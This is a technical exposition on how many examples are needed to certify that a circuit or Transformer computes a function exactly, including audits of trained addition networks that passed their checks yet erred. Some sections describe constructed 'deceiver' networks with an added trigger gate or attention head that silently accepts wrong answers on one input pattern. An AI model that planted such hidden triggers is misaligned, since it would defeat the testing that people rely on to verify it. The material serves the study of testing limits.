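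Every finite class $\mathcal H$ has at least one function that is easy to certify. We can find one by repeatedly picking an input on which two candidates disagree, dividing the candidates by their answers, and keeping the smaller group, until one function is left. Each step at least halves the number of candidates, so this takes at most $\log_2|\mathcal H|$ steps. The chosen inputs and the last function's answers on them form a certificate for that function. For circuits with polynomially many gates (no more than some fixed power of $d$, such as $d^2$), $\log_2|\mathcal H|$ is also polynomial in $d$.

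But the procedure chooses the function. In the class of 1,001 candidates, it stops after one step at a function that accepts a single input, and it can never reach the function that rejects everything. A developer who needs addition cannot substitute a function with a smaller certificate.

### One extra attention head in a Transformer

The proof for Transformers follows the same plan. A Transformer keeps a list of numbers, called coordinates, for each position of the input and updates these lists layer by layer. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It scores every position and, in the idealised model used for the proof, returns the average of a value read from the highest-scoring positions. The faulty Transformer has one extra head in its last layer and six extra coordinates at each position.

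Four of the six coordinates hold a code for how the bit at that position compares with the trigger pattern. The network's embedding table sets the starting coordinates for each bit at each position, so it can include this code directly. The new head gives each code a score and a value.

| Position | Code | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the pattern | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 0 | 0 |
| In the pattern, bit differs | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 2 | 0 |
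| In the pattern, bit matches | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 1 | 1 |

If any bit differs from the pattern, the mismatched positions score highest and the head returns 0. If every bit matches, the matching positions score highest and it returns 1. The head therefore acts as the trigger gate. The code has four coordinates because a Transformer normalises its numbers before a head reads them, shifting them to an average of 0 and rescaling them to a length of 1. These codes already have both properties, so normalisation leaves them unchanged.

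The other two coordinates start at 0 and receive two copies of the head's result. The original network accepts when a final score is at least 0. For each copy, the modified network adds the largest number it can represent, $F$, to this score to accept the block, or subtracts $F$ to reject it. The second copy is needed because the original score could be $F$. Subtracting $F$ once would then leave 0, which still means "accept", and subtracting it again would give $-F$. The original heads and layers put zero weight on all six new coordinates, so the original computation is unchanged.

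Each of the $2^t$ patterns again has its own faulty network, and a certificate needs at least $2^t$ examples. Without the addition, the original architecture contains functions with polynomial certificates, as long as it has polynomially many parameters and stores each in a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the input length. The proof applies to a fixed input length and relies on attention that picks out the highest scores, whereas Transformers used in practice spread their attention smoothly over all positions. A smooth head with widely separated scores can approximate picking out the highest ones, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

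### Faulty circuits for addition

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also build these faulty circuits for addition. Their correct recogniser needs only two threshold gates. For numbers $a$ and $b$ and a proposed sum $z$, let $\Delta=z-a-b$, which is 0 exactly when the sum is right. One gate can check that $\Delta$ is at least 0, but it would then accept every sum that is too large. The circuit therefore uses another gate, $q$, which outputs 1 when $\Delta\ge1$, and subtracts a large number in that case:

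$$\text{accept if}\quad \Delta-Mq\ge0,\qquad M=2^{n+1}.$$

A sum that is too small makes the score negative by itself. For a sum that is too large, $\Delta$ is at most $M-1$, so subtracting $M$ makes the score negative too.

The third gate, $t_\pi$, outputs 1 when the first number $a$ equals a chosen pattern $\pi$. The faulty circuit accepts if $\Delta-Mq+Mt_\pi\ge0$. Since $\Delta-Mq$ is never below $1-M$, adding $M$ always makes the score positive, so the circuit accepts any proposed sum when $a=\pi$.

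With 2-bit numbers, $a$ and $b$ run from 0 to 3, $z$ runs from 0 to 7, and $M$ is 8. Suppose the third gate detects $a=2$.

| a | b | z | Δ | q | Score with two gates | Score with three gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, accepts | 0, accepts |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −6, rejects | −6, rejects |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, accepts | 8, accepts |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | −5, rejects | 3, accepts wrongly |
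| 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3, rejects | 5, accepts wrongly |

Of the 128 possible inputs, 32 have $a=2$, and 4 of those are true sums. The circuit wrongly accepts the other 28. Three more circuits make the same error for $a=0$, $a=1$ and $a=3$. The smallest set of examples that rules out all four circuits has four false sums, one for each value of $a$. True sums don't help because all four circuits accept them.

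For 10-bit numbers there are 1,024 such circuits, and each errs on about 1 input in 1,024. About 3,000 random examples give a tester a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault in a given circuit. Ruling out all 1,024 circuits with a single list takes at least 1,024 chosen examples, or about 10,000 random ones for a 95 per cent chance of success. The number of examples needed grows exponentially with $n$, but it is modest at this size.

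| Bit length | Chosen examples to remove all the circuits | Random examples to catch one given circuit (95%) | Random examples to remove all the circuits (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,070 | 10,100 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 3.1 million | 17.7 million |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 3.2 billion | 25.5 billion |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 5.5 × 10^19 | 8.7 × 10^20 |

These circuits are only a small part of the three-gate class. Their triggers use the $n$ bits of $a$, but the theorem allows triggers that use all $3n+1$ input bits. To certify the two-gate recogniser against every three-gate circuit, a tester must run every possible input. A computer can run the 128 inputs for 2-bit numbers and the roughly 2.1 billion for 10-bit numbers, but not the $2^{193}$ for 64-bit numbers.

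### Tolerating some mistakes

Exact correctness may be too strict a requirement. An approximate certificate only has to rule out the candidates whose errors exceed some tolerance. How much this helps depends on whether we state the tolerance as an error rate or as a number of wrong inputs.

If the tolerance is a fixed error rate $\varepsilon$, polynomially many examples are enough for circuits with polynomially many gates. As with repeated attempts at a test, the chance that any candidate with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ survives $m$ random examples is at most $|\mathcal H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Once this falls below 1, some set of $m$ examples must remove them all, so

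$$m\approx\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|}{\varepsilon}$$

examples suffice. The count of circuits that keeps $\log_2|\mathcal H|$ polynomial keeps this number polynomial too. The lower bound that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis derive from trigger blocks is only of the order of $1/\varepsilon$. Circuits with longer triggers err too rarely to violate the tolerance, so the certificate can leave them alone.

A polynomial number of examples can still be large. A network with 200,000 parameters of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^6,400,000 functions, so for an error rate of one in a million the formula requires about 4.4 trillion examples. The rule of three requires only 3 million, but it applies only to a single network that the developer fixed before the test. A set that removes every bad candidate remains valid even if the developer trains the network on it.

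A recogniser of 64-bit sums with an error rate of one in a million could still be wrong on about 10^52 inputs. If we instead allow a fixed number of mistakes, or a number that grows only polynomially with $d$, the number of examples needed is again exponential in $d$. Each faulty circuit is wrong on at least half its block, or $2^{d-t-1}$ inputs. Whenever this exceeds the number of mistakes allowed, the certificate must rule out all $2^t$ circuits. Suppose we allow the 10-bit recogniser 1,000 wrong answers among its 2.1 billion inputs. Blocks with 20 fixed bits give circuits with at least 1,024 errors each, so certification against three-gate circuits still takes at least 1,048,576 examples. With 64-bit numbers and the same allowance, it takes at least 2^182.

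### The same gap in learning

György and colleagues prove a related result about learning that holds even for a single threshold gate, which they call a linear classifier. Such a gate can compute a rule that rejects every string of $d$ bits, or one that accepts only the string of all 0s. Each uniform random draw has a 1 in $2^d$ chance of being the all-0s string. Until that string is drawn, the two rules give identical labels, so no learning method can tell which one produced the data. Identifying the rule reliably therefore takes on the order of $2^d$ random examples.

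Achieving low average error takes far fewer examples than exact identification. In standard learning theory, bringing a linear classifier's average error below $1/d$ takes on the order of $d^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For 100-bit strings, some multiple of 10,000 examples brings the error down to 1 per cent, while exact identification takes about $10^{30}$ examples.

Because the learner sees only rejections in that example, György and colleagues add a balanced one. The rules $a\ge b$ and $a>b$ for two *m*-bit numbers each accept about half of all pairs, and they disagree only when the numbers are equal, which has probability $2^{-m}$. If the training set contains no ties, it is the same for both rules, so whatever function the learner returns is wrong for at least one of them. With fewer than $2^{m-1}$ random examples, there is at least an even chance of seeing no tie. The learner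 must therefore fail on one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4. For 32-bit numbers, this bound holds for up to about 2 billion examples.

The gap also appears for networks with continuous inputs. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) study how many samples are needed to reconstruct an unknown network with a small error at every point. The network's units are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units, weights of at most 2 and a permitted error of 1/1024, the number of samples needed exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This bound holds even if each sample is chosen based on earlier ones. If only the average squared error matters, the number needed grows polynomially with the number of inputs.

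Berner and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on 1,000 uniformly spread samples of a function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 70 times as large. They also note that the result is specific to the class. For example, $m$ samples fully determine a polynomial in one variable of degree below $m$.

### Would training produce such functions?

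The main objection to these proofs is that they cover every function a circuit or network could compute, including many that training might never produce. For example, each faulty addition circuit has a gate whose only effect is to spoil the answers for one value of $a$, and such a gate would not reduce the loss on ordinary training data.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis don't claim that training would create a network like the constructed deceivers. They also call their faulty trained Transformers "deceivers", but say this does not imply that those networks behave like the constructed ones. They don't claim to know how the certificate size grows with bit length for the functions that training produces.

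*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) raises the same objection to the theory of teaching. The classic analysis assumes a learner that may return any function consistent with the examples, whereas modern methods choose one by a definite rule. Knowing the rule can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. György and colleagues consider the maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary between the two labels as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For any linear target on $d$-bit strings, some set of at most $2d+2$ examples makes this learner return exactly the target. For 100-bit strings that is at most 202 examples, because a few points close to the boundary fix its position.

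The 202 examples depend on both the target and the learner. György and colleagues expect a neural network trained on such a small set to do very badly. They add that more powerful learners need larger sets, which may be infeasible to compute. Even the maximum-margin classifier loses the advantage when the examples are chosen at random. In their simulation of the comparison $a\ge b$, they drew examples at random from the inputs closest to the boundary, and the number needed for exact learning still grew exponentially with the length of the numbers.

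György and colleagues also answer part of the objection for neural networks. Many training methods are symmetric. Flipping all the labels in the training data flips the trained network's answers, and reordering the input positions makes the network learn the same rule with its positions reordered. They point out that multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network, have both symmetries under gradient training if the starting weights of the last layer are as likely to be positive as negative. Swapping the two numbers in $a\ge b$ and flipping the labels gives the rule $a>b$. A symmetric method is therefore equally likely to fail on either rule, so the earlier bound applies to each separately. When trained on fewer than $2^{m-1}$ uniformly random pairs, the network fails to learn $a\ge b$ exactly with probability at least 1/4.

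In this case ordinary training leaves errors on ties without any trigger gate, and a random test of similar size may well contain no ties. A developer who thinks of ties can easily fix this by adding some to the training data and the test. The result therefore shows less than the trigger constructions would if training produced them. Training on random examples can leave errors in rare places, but nobody has shown that it can leave them in exponentially many different places, which would make a certificate for trained networks exponentially large.

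A certificate smaller than the theorems allow would require either a proof that training cannot return most of the functions in the class or more information than the network's answers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis suggest letting the tester search for counterexamples or ask about the intermediate steps of a computation, but they leave open whether this would rule out trigger deceivers efficiently. For their three-gate addition circuits, reading the weights is enough, because the third gate's weights show the pattern that activates it.

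## Trained addition networks that pass their checks and still make errors

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained small Transformers to recognise correct sums and kept 450 that made no mistakes on two fixed checks. They then ran all 450 on every example in their held-out sets, and 55 made at least one mistake. The 8-bit recogniser with two errors is one of the 55.

These figures come from the latest version of the paper, which covers 8-, 10- and 12-bit numbers, with 150 networks for each. An earlier version covered only 10-bit numbers. It accepted networks that made a few mistakes on the checks, so it reported 63 faulty 10-bit networks out of 150 instead of 10.

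### Training and acceptance

All the networks have the same design, with four layers, two attention heads and about 205,000 parameters. For each bit length, 70 per cent of all pairs of numbers go into the training set, 5 per cent into the validation set and 25 per cent into the held-out set. As in the 8-bit case, each pair of *n*-bit numbers gives *n* + 2 examples, which are the correct sum and every version of it with one bit changed.

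Training on the accept-or-reject label alone was less reliable, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained the networks on the intermediate steps of the addition. For each column, a network learns to predict the sum of the two bits, that sum plus the incoming carry, the digit to write down, and the carry to pass to the next column.

Training reduces a weighted sum of the penalties for wrong predictions. The weights are 1 each for the final verdict and the column total, 1/2 for the outgoing carry, and 1/4 each for the digit to write down and the sum of the two bits.

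After training, the network receives only the two numbers and the proposed sum. It compares its own sum with the proposed one and combines the mismatch scores into a number close to the largest score, so one clear mismatch is enough for it to reject the proposal.

The researchers checked each network every 500 training steps on two samples chosen before training began. One sample was 20,000 pairs from the training set, and the other was 20,000 pairs from the validation set, or all 3,277 validation pairs for 8-bit numbers. They accepted a network the first time it passed both checks, and only then ran it on the held-out set.

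### Results on the held-out examples

| | 8 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | 16,384 | 262,144 | 4,194,304 |
| Held-out examples | 163,840 | 3,145,728 | 58,720,256 |
| Networks with errors, out of 150 | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Errors per faulty network | 2 | 1 to 29 | 1 to 292 |
| Median number of errors | 2 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Median error rate | 1 in 82,000 | 1 in 629,000 | 1 in 3.8 million |
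| Examples that at least one network got wrong | 2 | 72 | 2,515 |

The faulty 12-bit networks make more errors than the faulty 10-bit ones, but their held-out set is almost 19 times as large, so their typical error rate is lower. Their error counts are also very uneven, with a median of 15.5 and a mean of 57 (2,515 wrongly answered examples in total), so a minority of the networks made most of the errors.

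The other 395 networks got every held-out example right. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call them "test-exact" and stress that this does not mean exact on every possible input. The held-out set contains only a quarter of the pairs. If a network adds exactly one pair wrongly, and that pair is equally likely to be anywhere in the pool, the held-out set has a one in four chance of containing it. For each such network that the audit found, we should expect about three that it missed. The assumption that the error is equally likely to be anywhere is doubtful for 8-bit numbers, because a network can train on each training pair many times and is then less likely to get it wrong. It is more plausible for 12-bit numbers, where most training pairs may be new to the network, and some of the 106 test-exact networks for 12-bit numbers probably make errors.

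The earlier version of the paper reports something close to a second run of the 10-bit experiment. Networks qualified if they were at least 99.9 per cent accurate on each check, measured separately for true and false sums. Of the 150 that qualified, 98 made no mistakes on the validation check, but 11 of those made between 2 and 61 mistakes on the held-out set. That is 11 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the latest version, where networks also needed a perfect score on the training check. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

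In that experiment, all 52 networks that made a mistake on the validation check also made mistakes on the held-out set. About one in nine of the networks that passed the check still had a fault.

### Why the checks let these networks through

The validation check for 10-bit numbers has 240,000 examples, which sounds like a lot, but the median error rate among the faulty networks is only about 1 in 629,000. A network with the median of 5 errors in 3,145,728 examples would make 0.38 errors on average in a check of that size. If we treat the examples as independent, its chance of passing is

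$$\exp\left(-240{,}000\times\frac{5}{3{,}145{,}728}\right)\approx 0.68.$$

For 12-bit numbers, the check has 280,000 examples and the median faulty network makes errors on 15.5 in 58.7 million, so it would pass 93 per cent of the time. The worst 10-bit network, with 29 errors, would pass 11 per cent of the time, and the worst 12-bit network, with 292 errors, would pass about 25 per cent of the time.

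These figures are probably too low, because one wrong bit in a network's own sum tends to cause two errors on the same pair. If all errors came in twos, the median network's chance of passing would be about 0.83 for 10-bit numbers and 0.96 for 12-bit numbers.

A much stronger check was available for 12-bit numbers. The validation set contains 838,861 pairs, but the check used only 20,000 of them. The median faulty network would make about three errors on the whole validation set, which is a fifth the size of the held-out set, so it would pass only about 4.5 per cent of the time. Checking the whole set takes 42 times as long and would be slow to repeat every 500 steps, but a developer could do it once, after a network had passed the smaller check. Many of the 44 faulty networks would then have failed. This would help less for 10-bit numbers, because the median faulty network would still have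 a 37 per cent chance of passing.

The acceptance rule gives a network several attempts. Suppose that a 10-bit network has an error rate of 1 in 100,000 at ten successive checkpoints, and that its errors fall on different inputs each time because training keeps changing its parameters. If its error rate is the same on the training and validation checks, it has a 0.8 per cent chance of passing both at any one checkpoint, and about an 8 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten. The rule therefore favours networks that happen to pass both checks early, and it stops their training when they do. Further training might have removed some of the errors.

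### Ten examples or three million

The audit located each network's errors, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis could calculate how many examples it would take to expose every faulty network. For the ten faulty 10-bit networks, the minimum is ten examples, one from each network's error set, because no two of the networks share an error. A tester who draws at random from the 3,145,728 held-out examples needs 3,010,601 of them, or 95.7 per cent, for a 95 per cent chance of exposing all ten networks.

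Almost all of that number comes from one network. It makes a single error in the held-out set, so a random sample of $m$ examples contains that error with probability $m/3{,}145{,}728$. Raising this probability to 95 per cent takes 2,988,442 examples. The other nine networks together add only 22,159.

The published total is precise enough for us to work out how many errors the others made. Suppose that four networks make exactly two errors each and the remaining five make many more. With $N=3{,}145{,}728$ and $m=3{,}010{,}601$, the chance of catching all ten is

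$$\frac mN\left[1-\left(1-\frac mN\right)^2\right]^4\approx0.9570\times0.9926\approx0.95.$$

No other set of ten error counts fits both this total and the published median. The median of 5 is the average of the fifth- and sixth-lowest counts, and the fifth-lowest is 2, so the sixth-lowest must be 8. Half of the 10-bit networks make one or two errors and the other half make between 8 and 29, so none makes exactly five.

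We would expect two errors from a network that gets one bit wrong in the sum of one pair. The network with a single error may have got several bits wrong in one sum. It would then reject the true sum, but the false sum that matches its answer would differ from the true one in several bits, so it would not be in the held-out set. On this reading, five of the ten faulty networks add only one of the 262,144 held-out pairs incorrectly.

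These counts also give a survival curve, which shows how many of the ten faulty networks are still undetected, on average, after a given number of random examples. The average is 9.8 after 10,000 examples, 6.5 after 240,000 (the size of the validation check), and 2.7 after a million. The networks with eight or more errors are detected early, and the flat end of the curve comes from the five with one or two.

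The comparison between 10 and 3,010,601 is less informative about Transformers than it seems, because any network with a single error would require nearly the whole pool, whatever the task. The total falls to about 2.79 million without the single-error network, and to about 1.3 million if the four two-error networks are also removed. The experiment shows that training does produce networks with one or two errors in three million examples, and that these networks pass the kind of check developers use.

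For 12-bit numbers, 40 chosen examples expose all 44 faulty networks. At least one network makes only a single error, so random sampling would need at least 55.8 million of the 58.7 million examples.

The researchers had to run the entire held-out set to find the ten or 40 examples, so nobody could have written them as a test in advance. The examples are also tailored to these networks. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis note that their result is a certificate only for the observed networks on the held-out examples, and that it gives no lower bound for all the networks that training could produce.

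### Errors that differ from network to network

The ten faulty 10-bit networks had the same design and training data, but no two of them got the same held-out example wrong. Developers often test new versions of a program on inputs that earlier versions got wrong. Here, testing any one network on the held-out examples that the other nine got wrong would have revealed no errors.

The 12-bit networks' errors overlap slightly, so 40 examples can expose all 44 networks. The largest group in which no two networks share an error has 40 members.

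The networks could still share a weakness even though their error sets don't overlap. Suppose that all ten 10-bit networks failed only on pairs with a carry chain of nine or more positions. About 512 of the held-out pairs have one. If errors mostly come in twos, the ten networks fail on roughly 37 pairs in total. If these were scattered at random among the 512, there would be about one chance in three that no two networks failed on the same pair. The disjoint error sets make it unlikely that a short list of inputs is hard for every network, but a type of sum with several hundred members could still be hard for all of them. The networks could also share errors on inputs outside the held-out set.

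### The three highest output bits

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tried narrowing the search by keeping every true sum and only the false sums whose wrong bit is in one of the three highest positions. That leaves four examples per pair instead of *n* + 2.

| | 8 bits | 10 bits | 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the held-out examples kept | 40% | 33% | 29% |
| Share of the error locations kept | 100% (2 of 2) | 90.3% (65 of 72) | 80.0% (2,011 of 2,515) |

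Errors are therefore more than twice as common in the smaller set, partly because it keeps all the true sums. Suppose that every wrong answer causes one false rejection and one false acceptance, and that the wrong bits are spread evenly over all positions. For 10-bit numbers, the smaller set would then contain all the false rejections and 3 in 11 of the false acceptances, or 64 per cent of all errors. For 12-bit numbers, it would contain 62 per cent. The observed shares are well above these figures, so the high positions seem to be harder, but by less than the raw percentages suggest.

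The high positions are plausibly harder because carries from every lower column can reach them. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* found a similar pattern in networks that produce decimal sums. When these networks got a 20-digit sum wrong, they usually missed only a few digits, mostly in the two leading positions. Those sums were longer than any in training, so the failures are much more frequent and may have a different cause.

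The narrower search doesn't save much testing if the tester still samples at random. Some 10-bit and 12-bit networks have only one error in the smaller set, so the tester would have to sample at least 95 per cent of the set to have a 95 per cent chance of catching every network that errs there. That is about 996,000 examples for 10-bit numbers, down from three million, and 15.9 million for 12-bit numbers.

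Running the smaller set in full exposes all ten of the faulty 10-bit networks but only 43 of the 44 faulty 12-bit ones. The remaining network has no errors in that set. It accepts every held-out true sum, and its only mistakes are accepting false sums with a wrong bit in one of the ten lower positions. This network does not fit the pattern of errors coming in pairs. Its answer on the wrong bit may be so uncertain that it accepts either value. Testing only true sums, on the assumption that every faulty network rejects at least one, would never expose this network.

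The researchers do not claim to have found the best subset. A rule based on carries or on patterns in the two numbers might catch the same errors with fewer examples. The same choice of high positions kept 77.2 per cent of the error locations in the earlier version and 90.3 per cent in the latest. The difference may be due to the earlier version's looser acceptance rule, which let in networks with many more errors, covering 15,494 examples instead of 72.

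### How other trained adders fare

Published accuracy figures for other small addition networks would not distinguish them from the faulty networks in this audit. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small Transformers to add or subtract decimal numbers of 5 to 15 digits and tested each on a million questions. Of the 46, 29 got fewer than 10 questions wrong, which they describe as 99.999 per cent accuracy.

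All 54 of the faulty 10-bit and 12-bit recognisers have error rates below 10 in a million, so most of them would probably earn the same description. The description openly allows for some errors, but these can be numerous across the 10 billion possible questions in five-digit addition. If the million test questions were a uniform sample, a network that failed on nine of them would be expected to fail on about 90,000 of the 10 billion.

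An earlier single-layer network had reached 99 per cent accuracy but failed on questions where a carry passed through two or more digits. For example, it gave 555 + 446 as 0901 instead of 1001. Quirke and colleagues therefore added many such questions to the training data of the new networks.

They also found that all 27 accurate networks that could do addition used the same set of sub-tasks in the same order. One part of the network adds each pair of digits without the carry. Another determines whether the pair definitely sends out a carry, definitely does not, or might, depending on the pair to its right. Later steps settle the uncertain cases. The networks differed in which attention heads did each sub-task and in how much duplication they had.

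Such differences could explain why networks that add in the same way fail on different inputs, though Quirke and colleagues did not compare the networks' errors. Their account of the method is also too incomplete to rule out errors as rare as one in a million, because it leaves 6 per cent of the accuracy of one five-digit network unexplained. In that network, they kept the 48 of 152 parts that they had identified as useful and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The network retained 94 per cent of its original accuracy, but none when they kept 48 parts chosen at random, which is good evidence that they had found the main mechanism.

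Some checks in public use are far smaller. Papailiopoulos maintains a contest called AdderBoard for the smallest Transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy on 10,000 held-out problems. One entry, *MicroAdder*, reports that a trained network with 57 parameters answered all 10,010 test problems correctly. If those problems are a random sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300 on the network's error rate. The test is therefore more than adequate for checking the contest's 99 per cent requirement.

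The audit suggests that passing a test of 10,000 examples is weak evidence that a network is exact. If all ten faulty 10-bit networks are run on the same 10,000 examples, drawn at random from the held-out set, there is an 80 per cent chance that none of them makes an error. For the 44 faulty 12-bit networks, the chance is 65 per cent.

### What the rise from 8 to 12 bits can show

Of the 150 networks at each length, 1 was faulty for 8-bit numbers, 10 for 10-bit numbers and 44 for 12-bit numbers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the faulty share is about 3 to 12 per cent at 10 bits and about 22 to 37 per cent at 12 bits, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the increase. But several other things changed along with the bit length, so the increase may not be due to length alone.

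The tests on longer numbers had more examples, so they could detect rarer errors. The median faulty 12-bit network errs once in 3.8 million examples, and would have a 4 per cent chance of showing any error on a test the size of the 8-bit held-out set. To allow for this difference, we can average the error rate over all 150 networks at each length, including those with no errors. The average is about 0.8 errors per 10 million examples for 8-bit numbers, 1.5 for 10-bit numbers and at least 2.9 for 12-bit numbers. It still rises with length, but by a factor of less than 4, while the number of faulty networks rises by a factor of 44. The 8-bit average is based on only two errors, both from the same network.

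Networks trained on longer numbers got much less training per pair. A training step uses at most 512 examples, which is 51 pairs of 8-bit numbers or 36 pairs of 12-bit numbers. Over the 80,000 steps of the learning-rate schedule, an 8-bit network trains on each of its 45,875 training pairs about 89 times on average. A 10-bit network trains on each of its pairs fewer than five times on average, and a 12-bit network trains on at most a quarter of its 11.7 million pairs. The 12-bit networks have to generalise far more, so the rise could be due as much to having less training relative to the task as to the longer numbers.

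The networks also stayed the same size as the numbers got longer, and the share of pairs covered by the two checks together fell from 36 per cent for 8-bit numbers to 0.24 per cent for 12-bit numbers. A developer working with longer numbers would face the same limits, since nobody can check a fixed share of all 64-bit pairs. The trend may therefore reflect what happens in practice when testing effort stays the same, but it does not measure how length alone affects a network's errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis draw no conclusion from it about longer numbers, and three data points would be too few to choose between steady growth, exponential growth and a levelling-off.

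Testing only one architecture at one size, on a task that the researchers broke down into steps for the network, also limits how far the experiment generalises. Networks that learn only from the final answer would probably make more errors, but the audit did not include any. For 10-bit numbers, the held-out set contains only 0.15 per cent of the 2.1 billion possible inputs, and no proposed sum in it has more than one wrong bit. A network may accept other false sums, which the audit would not count. These gaps make the count of 55 more likely to be too low than too high for networks trained in this way and stopped at the same point.

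The early stopping, by contrast, could have raised the count. The researchers could measure its effect by training each accepted network for another few thousand steps and testing it again on the held-out set. They could also separate the effect of bit length from that of training by giving each length the same number of passes over its training pairs. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published either experiment or an independent repetition of the original audit.

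## Random tests compared with tests built from known hard cases

Each faulty recogniser in the 2026 audit made a few errors of its own, which nobody could have listed in advance. Errors were more predictable in the addition networks that Price and colleagues had studied ten years earlier. Nearly all of those networks failed on the same kind of sum, one in which a carry has to pass through many digits.

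Their design, the Neural GPU, came from Kaiser and Sutskever in 2015 and predates the Transformer. It applies the same few operations at every position of the input and repeats them as many times as there are positions. Each operation combines only neighbouring positions, so information moves a short distance per repetition, but longer numbers get more repetitions. Because the operations are the same everywhere, a network trained on short numbers can also process long ones.

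Price and colleagues trained networks on 20-digit numbers and tested them on much longer ones. Across 13 tasks, every run of the largest networks in their main comparison got below 1 per cent error on its training data, but only 53 per cent of the runs did so on the longer test inputs. The successful addition networks got over 99 per cent of uniformly random sums right. On sums built to have long carries, they typically failed once a binary carry had to pass more than about 20 positions, or a decimal carry more than about 6.

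To find out how widespread the problem was, they trained a decimal addition network 1,121 times with different random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the training data. For each network they recorded the number of carries at which its error rate passed 50 per cent. This number was between 7 and 9 for 94 per cent of the networks. It was at least 33 for another 5.5 per cent and at least 52 for about 1 per cent, and the highest was 112. They roughly extrapolated that it would take 200 million attempts to find a network that could carry across 1,000 digits. A power law drawn through the shares they give at 33 and 52 carries predicts several million attempts, so the estimate is very uncertain, but training either number of networks would be impractical.

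A random test hardly separates the best of these networks from the typical ones. By the carry-chain formula given earlier, only about 4 in a million random 100-digit decimal sums have a chain of 8 or more. A tester would need around a million random sums to distinguish a network that fails at 8 carries from one that works up to 112. A thousand sums, ten at each chain length from 1 to 100, would also distinguish them.

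One multiplication network with an error rate below 1 per cent on random 100-digit numbers failed much more often on highly symmetric numbers, and on pairs whose product was a power of the base or one less than a power of the base. Some networks multiplied 2 by 2 correctly but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they were padded in this way. These pairs are among the first that a person would try, but a random test would almost certainly miss them all, because there are 10^200 possible pairs of 100-digit strings.

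### Rarity and length

A network can fail on a long carry because it has seen too few examples of one, or because the carry is longer than any that fits in the training numbers. Both explanations predict that the binary networks will start to fail at about 20 positions, since a carry through all 20 positions of a 20-bit sum occurs once in about 2.1 million random sums and a longer one cannot occur. To separate the two explanations, Price and colleagues added training sums with long carries. The networks then usually handled a carry of 20 steps but still failed at 30, which is longer than the training numbers allow.

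The decimal networks are better evidence that rarity alone can cause failures. A chain of 8 fits easily into a 20-digit number, but only one in 1.7 million random 20-digit decimal sums has a chain of 8 or more. If these networks also trained on 20-digit numbers, most of them began to fail on chains that fit well within those numbers, at about the chain length where random training data stopped including examples.

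Length can also cause failures, even without carries. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* describes Transformers trained on numbers of up to five digits, all of which reached 100 per cent accuracy on new sums of that length. Those with absolute position embeddings, which label each position by its place in the input, got at most 3.1 per cent of six-digit sums right and none of the ten-digit ones. The researchers then removed carrying from the task, so that 99 and 35 gave 24, and these networks still failed on longer numbers. They attribute this to the networks learning the rules separately for each position, which leaves them with no rule for the sixth. Networks with relative embeddings, which encode the distance between positions, did much better. In the main comparison, the best design averaged 98.3 per cent on 15-digit sums, but none averaged more than 21.3 per cent at 20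 digits. A network of intermediate size, which was not in that comparison, got 57 per cent of 20-digit sums right.

As noted earlier, almost all of this last network's failures involved at least three carries, at least two of them consecutive, but so do about 98 per cent of random 20-digit sums. A network that failed for a reason unrelated to carries would therefore show nearly the same pattern. The paper also plots accuracy on sums with few carries and on sums with many, and comparing these is a better way to judge the role of carries.

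### Cascading carries in small Transformers

Most Transformers write an answer from left to right, so they must settle the leading digit before writing the lower ones. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, worked out how a one-layer network does this for five-digit decimal numbers. To write one digit of the answer, the network combines three pieces of information:

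- the last digit of the sum of the two digits in that column;
- whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less;
- whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the network stores the right digit for each, though they did not test this.

The method works for 45 + 55. To write the hundreds digit, the network detects that the tens column adds up to 9 and that the units column produces a carry, so it writes 1. For the thousands digit of 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens columns both add up to 9, so the answer depends on the carry from the units column, three places away. The network does not use that column for this digit, so it writes 0 instead of 1.

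Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from the network's method and then confirmed it by experiment. They wrote over 100 test questions by hand, including cascades such as 123 + 877 and 81818 + 18182. They had already made cascades more common in the training data, so a shortage of examples did not fully explain the failure. Quirke and colleagues later reported that adding more hard examples made training faster but did not reduce the remaining loss. Adding attention heads to a single layer did not reduce it either. The smallest design that reduced it significantly had two layers and three heads.

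A random test was enough to detect this failure. Exactly 1.35 per cent of random five-digit sums have a chain of three or more columns, and the one-layer network in the later paper got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26 per cent. The hand-made questions and the analysis of the network's method showed what was going wrong.

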